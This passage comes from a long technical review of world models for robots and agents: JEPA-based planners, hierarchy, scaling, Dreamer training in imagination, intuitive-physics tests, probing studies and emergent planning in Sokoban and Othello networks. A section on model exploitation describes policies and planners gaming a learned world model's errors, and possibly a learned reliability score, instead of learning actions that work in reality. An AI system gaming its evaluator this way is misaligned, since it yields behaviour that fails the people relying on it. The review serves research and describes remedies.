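1. The high-level planner searches for macro-actions l₁, …, l_H that minimise ‖z_g − F₂(l₁, …, l_H; z)‖₁, where F₂ is the model with large steps.
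2. It takes the first state on the predicted path, z̃₁, as a subgoal.
3. The low-level planner searches for arm movements that minimise ‖z̃₁ − F₁(a₁, …, a_h; z)‖₁, where F₁ is the ordinary world model.
4. The robot moves, and both levels plan again.

The subgoal replaces the researchers' intermediate pictures. With this addition, and given only the final picture, the robot placed the cup in 70% of 50 trials and the box in 60%. Success at opening and closing drawers rose from 30% to 70%. The remaining failures came mainly from misjudged depth and near misses, perhaps because the coarse subgoals leave out detail that the low-level planner needs.

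Larger steps also reduce the build-up of error. To look two seconds ahead, the ordinary model makes up to 16 predictions in a row, while the high-level model makes one. On recordings held back from training, the ordinary model was more accurate up to about one second ahead, and the high-level model was more accurate beyond a second and a half.

The benefit of the second level grows with the length of the task. In Push-T, a simulated task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, adding the second level raised success from 84% to 89% when the goal was 25 steps away, and from 17% to 61% when it was 75 steps away. Even with two levels, success was 28 points lower at 75 steps than at 25, so hierarchy only partly solves the problem of long tasks.

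Both levels in this system use the same latent space, so the high-level planner has to match every detail of the goal picture, even irrelevant ones. Zhang and colleagues instead gave each level its own latent space, as LeCun had proposed in 2022, and trained all the levels together. Each level predicts further ahead than the one below. In a simulated maze where the agent is a four-legged "ant", the upper levels kept information about the ant's position but not the pose of its legs. The legs swing much faster than the body travels, so their pose several steps later is hard to predict, and training pushes each level to keep what it can predict.

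This abstraction helps because the goal is to reach a place, regardless of the ant's pose. In the lowest latent space, almost every state far from the goal looked equally far away, so the planner couldn't tell which way to go, but in the higher ones the distance fell steadily along the corridors toward the goal. Planning with three levels instead of one raised success in the maze from 18% to 73% and used less computation.

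Most of that gain needed the full hierarchy. When the team kept a single-level planner and only measured distance in a higher latent space, the same model reached 22% at best. The manipulation tasks showed little abstraction, perhaps because nothing in them moves on timescales as different as those of the ant's legs and body. The three-level version also did badly on Push-T, probably because the recordings were too short to train the top level. On real robot data, Zhang and colleagues have only compared the planned paths with the paths human operators took, so it isn't yet clear whether a robot would perform better.

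A hierarchical planner can still be slow. According to *WARP-JEPA* (2026), planners of this type start with 25 to 800 candidate sequences at each level and refine them over 30 to 90 rounds. *WARP-JEPA* replaces this refinement with a network that proposes several plans in one pass, then uses the world model to pick the best.

### What a larger model adds

Another possible remedy is a better world model. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained successors to V-JEPA 2-AC that ranged from 22 million to 8 billion parameters. Their data came from 12 kinds of robot and included 6,692 hours with recorded actions, about a hundred times as much as V-JEPA 2-AC had.

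They found that prediction error falls with training compute C along a curve of the form

L(C) = E + A·C^(α − γ ln C)

where E is the error that remains however much compute they add. A curve fitted to models of up to 2 billion parameters predicted the errors of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models closely. Lower prediction error also went with better planning, so developers can estimate how well a model will plan before they put it on a robot.

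At first this held only for simple tasks. When the arm had to reach around a kitchen appliance, a 300-million-parameter model did better than one with a billion. Zholus and colleagues traced this to a mismatch between training and use, because they had trained the models to predict two steps from their own earlier predictions, while the planner relied on longer chains. After they extended these training chains to ten steps in the last phase of training, larger models did reliably better. Training a model on its own predictions directly counters accumulating error, because the model learns to recover from slightly wrong inputs.

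Abilities appeared in a consistent order as compute increased. Models first learned to move the gripper to a position, then to do so while holding an object, then to get around an obstacle, and last to push an object. No model succeeded at pushing with fewer than about 10²² training operations, roughly a hundred times what reaching required. This order makes sense because the arm moves in every recording, while contact with an object is brief and takes up a small part of the image.

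On a real arm, with a single goal picture and no hierarchy, the largest model grasped objects in 67% of trials, lifted them in 50% and completed pick-and-place in 27%. The rates for the 4-billion-parameter model were 60%, 30% and 21%. The two-level planner achieved 60% to 70% on pick-and-place with a much smaller model, but the objects and set-ups were different, so these figures don't show how much hierarchy helps compared with model size. The obvious next step is to combine hierarchy with a larger model.

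Adding more parameters may not help much further. Zholus and colleagues judge that their models are already close to the limit of what they can learn from the data, and that progress will probably need more varied recordings of robots acting. This counts somewhat against the view that machines can learn about the world mostly by watching. V-JEPA 2-AC needed very little action data to get started, but its successors seem to need more of it to keep improving. However, the team kept the video-trained encoder fixed, so the study doesn't test whether more or better video would also help.

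The form of the latent state may matter as much as size. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) organises its predictions around objects instead of image patches. Its success rate on four families of robot-arm tasks was 86.1%, compared with 35.2% for a planner built on V-JEPA 2.1, a later version of Meta's model. On placing objects, the rates were 76.7% and 0%. Giving V-JEPA 2.1 Slot-JEPA's predictor raised its overall rate to 58.3%, so the predictor accounts for nearly half of the overall gain.

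### Practising inside the predictions

All of these planners repeat their search every time the robot moves. The alternative is to train a policy in advance inside the world model. The policy chooses an action, the model predicts what follows, a learned reward model scores the result, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy. The trained policy can then act in the real environment without searching.

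The Dreamer agents work this way. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) introduced DreamerV3, the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch without human data. It alternated between playing the real game and practising in its model of the game.

Dreamer 4 never played the real game during training. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained it in three phases:

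1. The world model learned to predict recorded Minecraft videos, only a small share of which needed to include the player's actions.
2. A policy learned to imitate the recorded players, and a reward model learned to predict the recorded rewards.
3. The policy practised inside the world model, starting from recorded situations.

Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft after learning only from recordings. The task takes over 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, a sequence too long for any planner to search. Dreamer 4 instead practices in short runs inside its world model. A value function estimates the reward beyond the end of each run, so the world model never has to predict the whole game.

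Even so, the agent can't plan its first move by working back from the diamond. Its training discounts reward by a factor of 0.997 per step, so a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 5% of its value, and one 20,000 steps away counts for almost nothing. The agent therefore needs nearer goals that are each rewarded, and Hafner and colleagues trained it on multiple tasks. Like the robot planners, it depends on someone or something to divide a long job into stages.

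A trained policy is fast, but unlike a planner it may need more training before it can pursue a new goal. Errors in the world model also affect the two differently. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that a planner uses a bad prediction to choose the next action, while practice in imagination carries the error into the policy and its value estimates. A planner that misjudges one push can correct itself after the next image, but a policy that has practised with a simulated cup that slides too easily will push real cups too gently until someone retrains it.

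Later work applies the same idea to vision-language-action models, which otherwise need slow and expensive practice on real robots. *WoVR+* (2026) tested two such policies on three tasks, running each combination 120 times in a learned model and 120 times on a real robot. The success rates in the two settings had a correlation of 0.97. This is encouraging, but six pairs of success rates is a small sample. A high correlation also shows only that the learned model ranks policies and tasks correctly, and the model could still overestimate every success rate.

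Another of the paper's experiments hints at such optimism. The model generated 512 attempts, of which 480 counted as successes, compared with 401 of 500 in the environment that supplied its training data. Imitating the successful generated attempts raised a policy's success rate from 71% to 91% when every trial began from fixed starting conditions, but only from about 73% to 77% when the starting conditions were randomised.

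### Plans that exploit the model's mistakes

Prediction errors accumulate even when a planner chooses its actions at random. Searching for the best plan adds a second problem, because the plans that look best are disproportionately the ones the model is wrong about. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) calls this model exploitation and describes it as the typical failure of using a world model to improve behaviour.

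Suppose every candidate plan would leave the cup 5 cm from the target, and the model's estimates are off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 cm. If the planner compares ten plans, the best will appear to leave the cup about 3.5 cm away, and if it compares a thousand, about 1.8 cm away. The cup still ends up 5 cm from the target, so searching more plans only makes the planner's estimate for the plan it chooses less accurate.

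Real errors can do more harm than random ones because a model is least reliable about actions missing from its training data, and a planner can still propose those actions. If no recording shows an arm swinging fast near a glass, the model might predict that the gripper passes straight through the glass, and the planner would treat that path as a shortcut. Assran and colleagues limited each movement to about 13 cm because larger ones were less well represented in the models' training data.

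A policy trained in imagination has far more chances to find such errors, because it trains for millions of steps and reinforcement learning strengthens any behaviour that scores well. *HaWMPO* (2026) warns that a policy may learn to exploit the model's biases instead of learning actions that work in real environments. The policy also reaches new situations as it changes, and *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) notes that a model trained on the old policy's behaviour is most likely to fail in these.

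Researchers have proposed several remedies:

- Stay close to recorded behaviour. Dreamer 4's training penalises the policy for moving away from a frozen copy that imitates the human players. *WARP-JEPA* likewise has its planner choose only among proposals that resemble behaviour in the data.
- Keep the imagined sequences short. A system called WoVR starts them from selected moments in real recordings, so that errors have less time to build up.
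- Keep updating the model. World-VLA-Loop feeds attempts by the improved policy back into the world model's training.
- Estimate where the model is unreliable. *HaWMPO* trains a separate model to score how far each imagined sequence has drifted from reality, and uses the score to limit the effect of bad sequences on the policy.

Staying close to recorded behaviour is the simplest of these, but it gives up part of the appeal of a world model, which was the hope that a robot could work out a solution nobody had shown it. A planner limited to familiar actions can still combine them in new orders, but it will reject a new movement even when the model predicts its outcome correctly. Estimating the model's reliability is more promising in principle, because the planner could then try unfamiliar actions whose outcomes the model predicts well. But the estimate comes from another learned network,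 which a policy might also learn to exploit.

### Goals that a picture can't express

Zholus and colleagues made goal pictures by moving the arm through a set motion and placing the object by hand. This is fine for an experiment but impractical for a task like wiping a table, because a person would have to wipe the table first to make the picture.

Pictures also specify too much. The goal picture of a dry table includes the positions of the chairs and the arm, and the light from the window. The distance in latent space reflects all of these differences unless the encoder has learned to discard them, so the planner may choose actions that match irrelevant details. The higher levels in Zhang and colleagues' hierarchy reduce this problem by dropping fast-changing detail. But they keep slow, predictable features, such as the positions of the chairs, which aren't necessarily what the person cares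 about.

In other respects a picture specifies too little, because it shows the desired result but not how to reach it. A plan that carries a full cup upright can score the same as one that spills half the contents out of the camera's view. Instructions such as "don't wake the baby" or "ask me before you throw anything away" can't be given as a picture. In LeCun's design, separate cost terms could cover such conditions along the whole predicted path, but someone would have to write or train each term, and the latent state would have to contain the information it needs.

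Language is the natural alternative to goal images, and Assran and colleagues name it as a direction for future work. *FF-JEPA* (2026) uses neither. It learns which latent state should come next from unlabelled demonstrations of a task, and gives these states to the planner as subgoals. In preliminary simulated tests on Push-T, it did well on long tasks where the ordinary planner failed. It needs demonstrations of each task, though they don't have to include the actions, so it is less able to take on a new goal without new data.

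## What emerges from learning to predict the physical world

A planner such as V-JEPA 2-AC is limited by the physics its world model has learned, and LeCun's argument assumes that a network can learn this physics from raw sensory data. That assumption is hard to test because a network may contain information about solidity or gravity that has little effect on its predictions. It may also predict accurately by relying on patterns that no longer hold when conditions change. Even a network that predicts well may not be able to plan, because planning also requires comparing possible actions.

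### Surprise at impossible events

Psychologists test what infants expect by showing them two nearly identical scenes, one of which breaks a physical rule, and measuring which they look at longer. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025), Garrido, Ballas, LeCun and colleagues gave a version of this test to V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2. Like its successor, V-JEPA had learned by filling in missing parts of videos, and it had no training on the test material.

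To measure surprise, the team gave the network the first frames of a clip and compared its prediction for the later frames with its encoding of what actually followed:

surprise = ‖predicted latent state − observed latent state‖₁

If a ball rolls behind a screen and never comes out, the network's prediction error should be higher than for a matching clip in which the ball reappears. The network gets a pair right if its error is higher for the impossible clip, so random guessing would average 50% accuracy.

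V-JEPA got 98% right on IntPhys, a benchmark of simple computer-generated scenes. On two other benchmarks, GRASP and InfLevel-lab, it got 66% and 62%. VideoMAEv2, which learns by reconstructing missing pixels, did only slightly better than untrained networks with random weights. The comparison with untrained networks matters because low-level differences between clips are sometimes enough to identify the impossible one. In GRASP's tests of whether objects need support, for example, untrained networks averaged 58%, compared with 98% for a smaller version of V-JEPA.

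The smaller version did not do significantly better than untrained networks on collisions or solidity, which a robot most needs to understand when its gripper is near a glass. Garrido and colleagues suggest that such interactions may be too rare in the training videos, that the frame rate may be too low, or that a learner may have to handle objects itself.

The network scored over 70% on every property in IntPhys after training on only 128 hours of unique tutorial footage, repeated many times. Training it explicitly to predict the end of each clip seemed to make it slightly worse. Garrido and colleagues conclude that prediction in a learned latent space is enough to acquire intuitive physics, without built-in knowledge of objects.

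That conclusion holds up less well in realistic scenes. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) is a harder benchmark with photorealistic settings, moving cameras and objects that stay hidden for longer.

| Network | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Cosmos | 85.4% | 49.4% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4% | 53.8% |

People scored 96.4% on IntPhys 2. The networks' scores may overstate their ability, since Bordes and colleagues ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best result. Some of the drop may reflect poor memory rather than a poor grasp of physics. V-JEPA typically processes three or four seconds of video at a time, and if the ball was last visible before that window, its failure to reappear won't register as a prediction error.

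In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) tested the comparison with infants more directly. They trained a V-JEPA network on 472 hours of video from head cameras that three children wore between the ages of 6 and 32 months. It scored 50% on IntPhys 2. A network trained on 128 hours of tutorial video scored 54%, and a V-JEPA 2 network trained on over 1.7 million hours scored 52%.

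Su and colleagues conclude that visual data alone may not be enough and suggest adding data on the child's own movements. This is plausible, given how much infants learn by dropping things, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. If a network with thousands of times more video also performs near chance, the test is too hard to show whether a network learns more from one kind of video than another. The 472 hours are also only about 3% of the 16,000 waking hours in LeCun's calculation.

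### What the error responds to

More basically, prediction error may not measure physical surprise at all. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) rendered a ball falling towards either a solid platform or a gap. For each setting, one clip shows the ball stopping at platform height and another shows it continuing to fall. The ball should stop at the platform but fall through the gap, so each setting has one physically possible clip and one impossible clip.

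Across 256 versions of the scene, V-JEPA 2 had a higher average error when the ball stopped, whether or not there was a platform beneath it. The error depended on how the ball moved rather than on whether the movement was possible. When Hristov and colleagues classed every clip with an error above a fixed threshold as impossible, they were right 80.7% of the time over the gap but only 27.1% on the platform, an average of 53.9%. They also misclassified about 69% of the possible clips as impossible.

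In a separate test on videos of interacting objects, repeating a single frame throughout a clip produced a higher average error than the original clip, even though nothing happens in it. Changing the colours throughout a clip lowered the error. A robot that treated high prediction error as a sign of something physically wrong would therefore raise many false alarms.

Both IntPhys benchmarks use sets of four clips in which an outcome that is possible in one pair is impossible in the other, so a simple preference for one kind of movement would score about 50%. V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys, which such a preference can't explain, so it must have learned something about the simple scenes. But the ball experiment shows that a network can score near 50% on a balanced test while responding strongly and consistently to something other than physics.

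### Physics that a probe can read

A network may contain physical information that its prediction error doesn't reflect. Probes can find this information, but as with OpenVLA, a successful probe doesn't show that the network uses it.

In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) trained probes on each layer of V-JEPA 2 to distinguish possible from impossible IntPhys clips. Accuracy was near 50% in the early layers, rose sharply to between 85% and 95% about a third of the way through the network, and declined again towards the output. Other probes could read an object's speed from the earliest layers, but its direction of motion only from the depth where the IntPhys probes began to succeed.

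V-JEPA 2 seems to work differently from a video game's physics engine, which would store an object's direction of motion once and reuse it whenever it was relevant. In V-JEPA 2's activity, the directions that encode motion were almost at right angles to those that separate possible from impossible events. The network might therefore represent which way a cup is sliding without using that information to determine whether the cup can pass through a wall.

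Joseph and colleagues also intervened on the network by suppressing local processing in certain attention heads, the components that combine information from different parts of a video. Performance on physics and on detecting shuffled frames fell substantially, while image classification barely changed. This is causal evidence that the two abilities rely on some of the same components for processing motion, but it doesn't show that the network has learned a general law.

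Networks that don't predict in latent space also encode this physical information. Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, compared the V-JEPA family with the VideoMAE family and with LTX-Video, which generates video. On IntPhys 2, their strictest measure required a probe to rate both possible clips in a scene above both impossible ones, which random ratings would do one time in six. VideoMAE reached 74% and V-JEPA 2 reached 66%, a difference of about four of the 51 test scenes. On a different set of paired videos, V-JEPA came first with 95%. LTX-Video generally did worse with the most powerful probe.

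So VideoMAE-type networks, which showed almost no knowledge of physics in Garrido and colleagues' surprise test, contain a good deal of physical information that a suitable probe can use. But the scores depend heavily on the probe. V-JEPA's score on the paired videos fell from 95% to 48% when Punzo and colleagues used a probe that could only compute a weighted sum of averaged activity. The stronger probe could itself compare moments in the video, so it may have done some of the reasoning that appears to come from the network.

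### When prediction recovers the right variables

A latent state is more useful for planning if it contains the quantities that actions change, such as the position of a gripper or a cup. In *Emergent Semantic Representations in World Models through Physical Interaction without Linguistic Supervision*, Fang (2026) looked for such quantities in a very small world model. An agent moved at random through an empty grid world for 100,000 steps, without language or rewards. It saw only nearby squares, and the model learned to predict the next latent state from the current one and the agent's action.

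A probe could then identify which of four directions the agent was facing 64.7% of the time. Chance is 25%, but a probe on an untrained encoder reached 54.7%, so most of the accuracy came from the observations and the network's architecture rather than from training. The evidence for position is better. Fang measured whether places close together in the grid also had similar latent states. The correlation rose from 0.029 before training to 0.144 after it, which is a real improvement but still weak.

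Fang calls these representations semantic, but they concern only where the agent is and which way it faces. They may be useful later for attaching words like "left" and "near", though the experiment did not attach any. Fang also argues that the same geometric structure supports both prediction and spatial meaning, because both failed when a training penalty was too strong. But that penalty made the encoder collapse, which would have ruined any ability that depended on the latent state.

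A failed experiment in the same paper is more informative. The agent moved randomly in four rooms joined by narrow doorways, but it spent under 3% of its steps outside the room where it started, and the probe for direction never got above 30%. The model learned from random movement only where that movement took the agent to enough different places.

Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, arrived at a similar condition mathematically. LeJEPA is a type of JEPA that avoids collapse by pushing its latent states towards a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve in many dimensions. Suppose the true state of the world is a list of numbers z, and the network sees only images that depend on z in some complicated way. The main theorem makes these assumptions:

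- The numbers in z vary independently of one another, each following the same bell curve.
- The distribution of states stays the same over time.
- Each number changes by the rule z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²)·η, where ρ is between 0 and 1 and η is fresh Gaussian noise.
- The network's output has as many dimensions as z.

Write h(z) for the latent state that the network assigns to z. LeJEPA makes the latent states of successive moments as similar as possible while keeping their overall distribution Gaussian:

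minimise the average of ‖h(z′) − h(z)‖², with h(z) Gaussian

Klindt and colleagues proved that the minimum occurs only when h(z) = Qz, where Q is a rotation or reflection, so the network recovers the true variables exactly, apart from the choice of axes.

This is because distorted versions of a variable are harder to predict. Under the rule above, a feature proportional to z has a correlation of ρ from one moment to the next, while a purely quadratic feature has ρ² and a cubic one ρ³. If ρ is 0.9, the quadratic and cubic correlations are 0.81 and about 0.73. Mixing in nonlinear features makes successive states less alike, so training favours linear ones. If training gets close to the minimum without reaching it, the errors in the recovered variables are still limited.

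The theorem's converse is that, among worlds whose variables are independent, stationary and subject to additive noise, only Gaussian ones guarantee this kind of recovery. Klindt and colleagues illustrated the difference with a simulated two-jointed arm. When they drew the joint angles from the assumed distribution, with successive angles closely related, the match between the angles and the latent state had an R² of 0.95, where 1 is perfect. When the angles came from an agent pursuing goals, they explained at most half of the variation in the latent state. Paths planned in the latent space learned from the agent's data were also less efficient to follow.

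Real robot data will usually look more like the second case. The gripper and the sponge stop varying independently as soon as the gripper picks up the sponge, and a glass falling off a table doesn't move by small random changes. The theorem also concerns only the state, so a planner still needs to learn how each action changes it. The result explains how prediction can recover the right variables and gives a reason to collect varied, exploratory data, but it doesn't guarantee recovery from ordinary kitchen video.

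### A planner that nobody built in

The clearest case of strong emergence remains DRC, the Sokoban agent that learned from reward alone. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* counts the agent as a planner only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence.

The puzzles have an 8 × 8 grid with four boxes and four targets. For every square, the researchers trained one probe to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another to predict the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe could also predict "never". The probes predicted far more accurately from the agent's internal activity than from the visible board, which suggests that the agent, not the probe, had worked out the route. Together, the predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes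 to targets.

When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move, the paths that the probes read from its activity also became better predictions of what it later did.

To test whether the plans affected behaviour, the researchers built puzzles with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's learned pattern for "never" to the agent's activity at squares on the short route, and a pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the agent solved the puzzle by the long route after this change, and how often it did so after random patterns of similar strength were added instead.

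| Layer changed | Agent's route: learned pattern | Agent's route: random pattern | Box's route: learned pattern | Box's route: random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

This is the kind of evidence that Molinari and colleagues' study of OpenVLA lacked.

The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is less systematic, and consists mainly of examples in which it drops an obvious but blocked route for a longer one. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found a mechanism that could produce this behavior in a similar Sokoban network. The network stores future moves in particular channels of its memory. Its connections extend these moves forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and encode how each action changes position. At an obstacle, negative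 values spread back along the path and erase its last few steps, so another path can replace it.

So the network learned part of a world model without being trained to predict the next state. Sokoban suits this kind of solution unusually well because everything that happens depends on neighbouring squares, and the network's connections also link neighbouring squares. Researchers have found some evidence of planning in a simplified Pac-Man game and in a different type of network, but they don't know whether a general-purpose agent would learn to plan in a messier environment like a kitchen.

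### Puzzles solved in generated video

Video generators are a closer test of what physical prediction can produce, because they are trained largely to generate plausible sequences of images. *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025) describes Google's Veo 3 solving mazes and other visual puzzles by generating a video of the solution. It compares this "chain-of-frames" to a language model's chain of thought. Each frame differs slightly from the one before, so the generator can reach an answer in steps, without a separate search procedure.

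Later tests found that a convincing video can still break the rules of the puzzle. *Reasoning via Video* (2025) tested generators on several kinds of maze and on Sokoban, scoring fidelity to the maze separately from following the rules. On Sokoban, the stronger version of Veo 3.1 had the highest fidelity score of six proprietary models (95.8) but the second-lowest rule score (2.5, in a range from 2.0 to 3.6). OpenAI's Sora 2 did better overall, with fidelity scores above 95 on every puzzle type and rule scores between 3.2 and 4.1. These were 2025 models, so the scores are weak evidence of what current generators can do.

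Even a perfect score wouldn't show how the model reached the answer. It might compare several routes internally before the marker moves, or extend one route in a way that resembles the solved mazes in its training videos. The DRC researchers could distinguish between these possibilities because they read the agent's plan before it moved and then changed the plan. Video generators also take written instructions, so their successes don't show what a network learns from images alone.

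### What competence at many goals implies

*General Agents Contain World Models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals, its policy must contain enough information to reconstruct a model of its environment. The theorem starts from the agent's behaviour rather than the inside of its network, and it applies to the agent however it was trained.

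The proof works by offering the agent choices between goals. Suppose that pushing a cup moves it onto a tray with probability P, and the agent can put the cup back and try again. Give the agent 100 pushes and let it choose between landing the cup on the tray "at most k times" and "more than k times". Its first action shows which goal it has chosen. A competent agent picks the more likely goal, so it chooses "more than k" when k is low and "at most k" when k is high. If it switches when k is about 80, P must be close to 0.8. Repeating this for every state and action gives a complete model without looking inside the agent.

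The error in each recovered probability is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where n is the maximum number of steps in the goals, each step being a smaller goal, and δ is how far the agent may fall short of the best possible success rate, as a fraction of that rate. With P at 0.8 and δ at 0.1, the bound is about 0.19 for n = 11 and 0.06 for n = 101. Agents that handle longer goals must therefore contain more accurate models.

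The guarantee holds only under demanding conditions. The environment must have a finite number of states, all visible to the agent and reachable from one another, and its rules must not change. The agent must perform well on every goal up to the given length, including strange ones like getting a cup onto a tray at most 80 times. The guarantee also does not hold for agents that pursue only immediate, one-step goals, because such agents can behave optimally without containing enough information to recover the probabilities.

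A skill like SayCan's "pick up the sponge" falls outside the theorem because it pursues one short goal. It can work well without information about what happens to the glass beside the sponge. A VLA that reliably followed long and unfamiliar instructions would be a better candidate, and the theorem suggests that it would have to learn a good deal about the consequences of its actions. But no current VLA comes close to this competence, and the theorem assumes that earlier states can be reached again, which isn't true once a glass breaks. The theorem also shows only that the information can be recovered from the agent's choices, not that the agent makes those choices by running a model forward.

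### Good predictions from a wrong map

Accurate prediction alone guarantees much less. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The networks almost always proposed legal turns, and their routes usually reached the destination. By the standard tests, they seemed to have learned the street map.

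The networks had not learned an accurate map of the city. They often treated two routes ending at the same junction differently, even though the same turns should be possible from there. When the researchers reconstructed the map implied by a network's routes, it included streets that don't exist and that would have had to pass over other streets. These errors hardly mattered on ordinary journeys. But when the researchers forced occasional detours, replacing about 1% of turns, a network trained on shortest routes completed only about two thirds of its journeys. A network trained on random walks through the city did much better, probably because its training had covered more of the map. That fits the results from Fang's four rooms and Klindt and colleagues' two-jointed arm.

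The taxi results are consistent with the theorem. The networks were competent on the journeys they had seen, but the theorem requires competence on every goal of a given length. Detours are a simple way to check for this broader competence.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, ran a similar test on orbits. They trained a network to predict the paths of planets in simulated solar systems, and its predictions were very accurate. They then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet, and looked for a formula that matched its outputs. If the network had learned Newton's law of gravity, the formula should have been that law. Instead, the formulas they found made no physical sense and changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

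Predictions like these may be enough for watching the sky, as in LeCun's example of astronomers, but not for working out what would happen if a planet's mass doubled. Low error on held-out video is poor evidence that a world model can support planning, because a robot's actions often lead to situations missing from the recordings. Developers also need to test the model on unfamiliar actions and detours.

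### Which results show which kind of emergence

Weak emergence has the best support. V-JEPA 2-AC and its successors predict well enough for an added search procedure to choose useful robot arm movements. Klindt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, planning in the learned latent space is as good as planning with the true variables.

The Sokoban networks provide strong evidence that planning can emerge from training, though they learned from reward rather than prediction. Video generators learned mainly from producing video, and their solutions suggest that they may plan, but nobody has yet found and altered a plan inside one, as researchers did with DRC.

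The probing studies, including Fang's, mostly show that information is present in the network. The surprise tests go a little further because they measure the network's own predictions, which do respond to violations of physical rules in simple scenes. The theorem about general agents, like the probing studies, covers what information a policy must contain and not how the agent uses it.

No one has yet shown that a network trained only to predict the physical world compares alternative actions internally, and that altering this comparison changes the result. Until someone does, the evidence supports LeCun's proposal to learn the physics from prediction and build the planner separately.

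## What language models learn about the world from text and images

LeCun's argument depends on the premise that text contains too little information about the world for a network to learn a model of it. Researchers can test part of this premise in small artificial worlds, where they know the true state at every moment and can look for that state inside a network trained only on symbols.

### A board the network never saw

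Othello is a two-player game on an 8 × 8 board. A player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then flip to the player's colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT network on the records of 20 million games. Each record listed the squares played, such as "C4" and "H6", and the moves were random but legal. The network started without the rules or any information about which squares are neighbours. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 93% of the time before training and 0.01% of the time after.

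The network hadn't simply memorised games. A second copy was trained on records that left out one of the four possible opening moves, and therefore a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate on games it had never seen was still only 0.02%.

The team then trained probes to read the contents of each square from the network's activity. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, but slightly more complex probes brought the error down to 1.7%. On an untrained network, the complex probes got about a quarter of squares wrong.

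To test whether the network used this board, Li and colleagues changed the network's activity until the probe showed a different position, for example with a black disc on E6 instead of a white one, and then let the network finish its computation. Flipping a disc changes which moves are legal, so they counted the predicted moves that were illegal on the edited board and the legal moves the network missed. Over 1,000 positions the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for the predictions made before the edit. In another 1,000 positions, which no legal game could reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59.

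This is strong evidence that the represented board determines which moves the network predicts. The results for unreachable positions are especially convincing because the network can't have learned the right answers from similar games. But the experiment doesn't show planning. The network learned which moves are legal, not which ones win, and the researchers didn't test whether it predicts and compares the boards that several moves would lead to.

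Later work strengthened this result. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found linear representations of the board in the same network. This is stronger evidence because a simpler probe is less able to compute the board layout itself. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5. All seven learned the board layout, with accuracy of up to 99%, and represented it in similar ways.

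### A robot described only by its program

Computer programs are a harder test, because a program lists commands without stating what each one does. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, trained a language model on short programs that steer a simulated robot around a grid with commands such as "move" and "turn right". Each of the 500,000 training texts gave five starting grids, the five grids that the program turned them into, and then the program, but not the grids in between. Given new sets of starting and final grids, the trained model wrote a correct program for 92% of them.

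As the network generated a program, probes were used to predict where the robot would be after each command, which way it would face and whether an obstacle would block it. The most powerful probe averaged about 82% accuracy. Accuracy rose through the second half of training and closely tracked the share of correct programs.

A powerful enough probe might be tracing the robot's path itself, from a list of commands stored in the network. To check, Jin and Rinard changed what the commands meant without changing the network. In one version, they swapped the meanings of "turn right" and "turn left". They worked out where the robot would have gone under the new meanings and trained new probes to read those positions from the same network activity. If the network stored only a list of commands, the new probes should have done as well as the old ones. Instead, their accuracy was lower by 5.9 percentage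 points with the simplest probe and 1.7 with the most powerful. A more drastic change, in which "turn right" meant "move", lowered accuracy by 10.1 and 6.2 points.

The drastic version is not an entirely fair comparison, because it gives the probe more changes to track. Its commands for picking up and putting down markers turn the robot, while in the original language they don't move or turn it. Swapping left and right avoids this problem, but the drop is small. The experiment therefore shows that the network holds some information about the robot's position that the probe didn't compute itself. Unlike the Othello researchers, Jin and Rinard never edited the network's activity, so the experiment doesn't show that the network uses the position to choose the next command.

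They also report that the network represents states the program hasn't reached yet. Their best probe predicted the robot's state two commands ahead with 77% accuracy. But someone who knew the current state exactly and assumed it would stay the same would be right 76% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the network represents future states.

The two studies refute the strongest form of the premise, that a network trained to predict symbols can learn only which symbols tend to go together. They are weaker evidence about ordinary text, because their training texts include everything that affects the worlds they describe. An Othello record determines the colour of every disc, and Jin and Rinard's training texts include complete pictures of the grid. A recipe leaves out nearly everything about how a wet glass behaves in a gripper. Even a complete record does not guarantee a good model,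 since the networks trained on accurate taxi directions learned a false map of Manhattan.

### Ratings of smell, touch and movement

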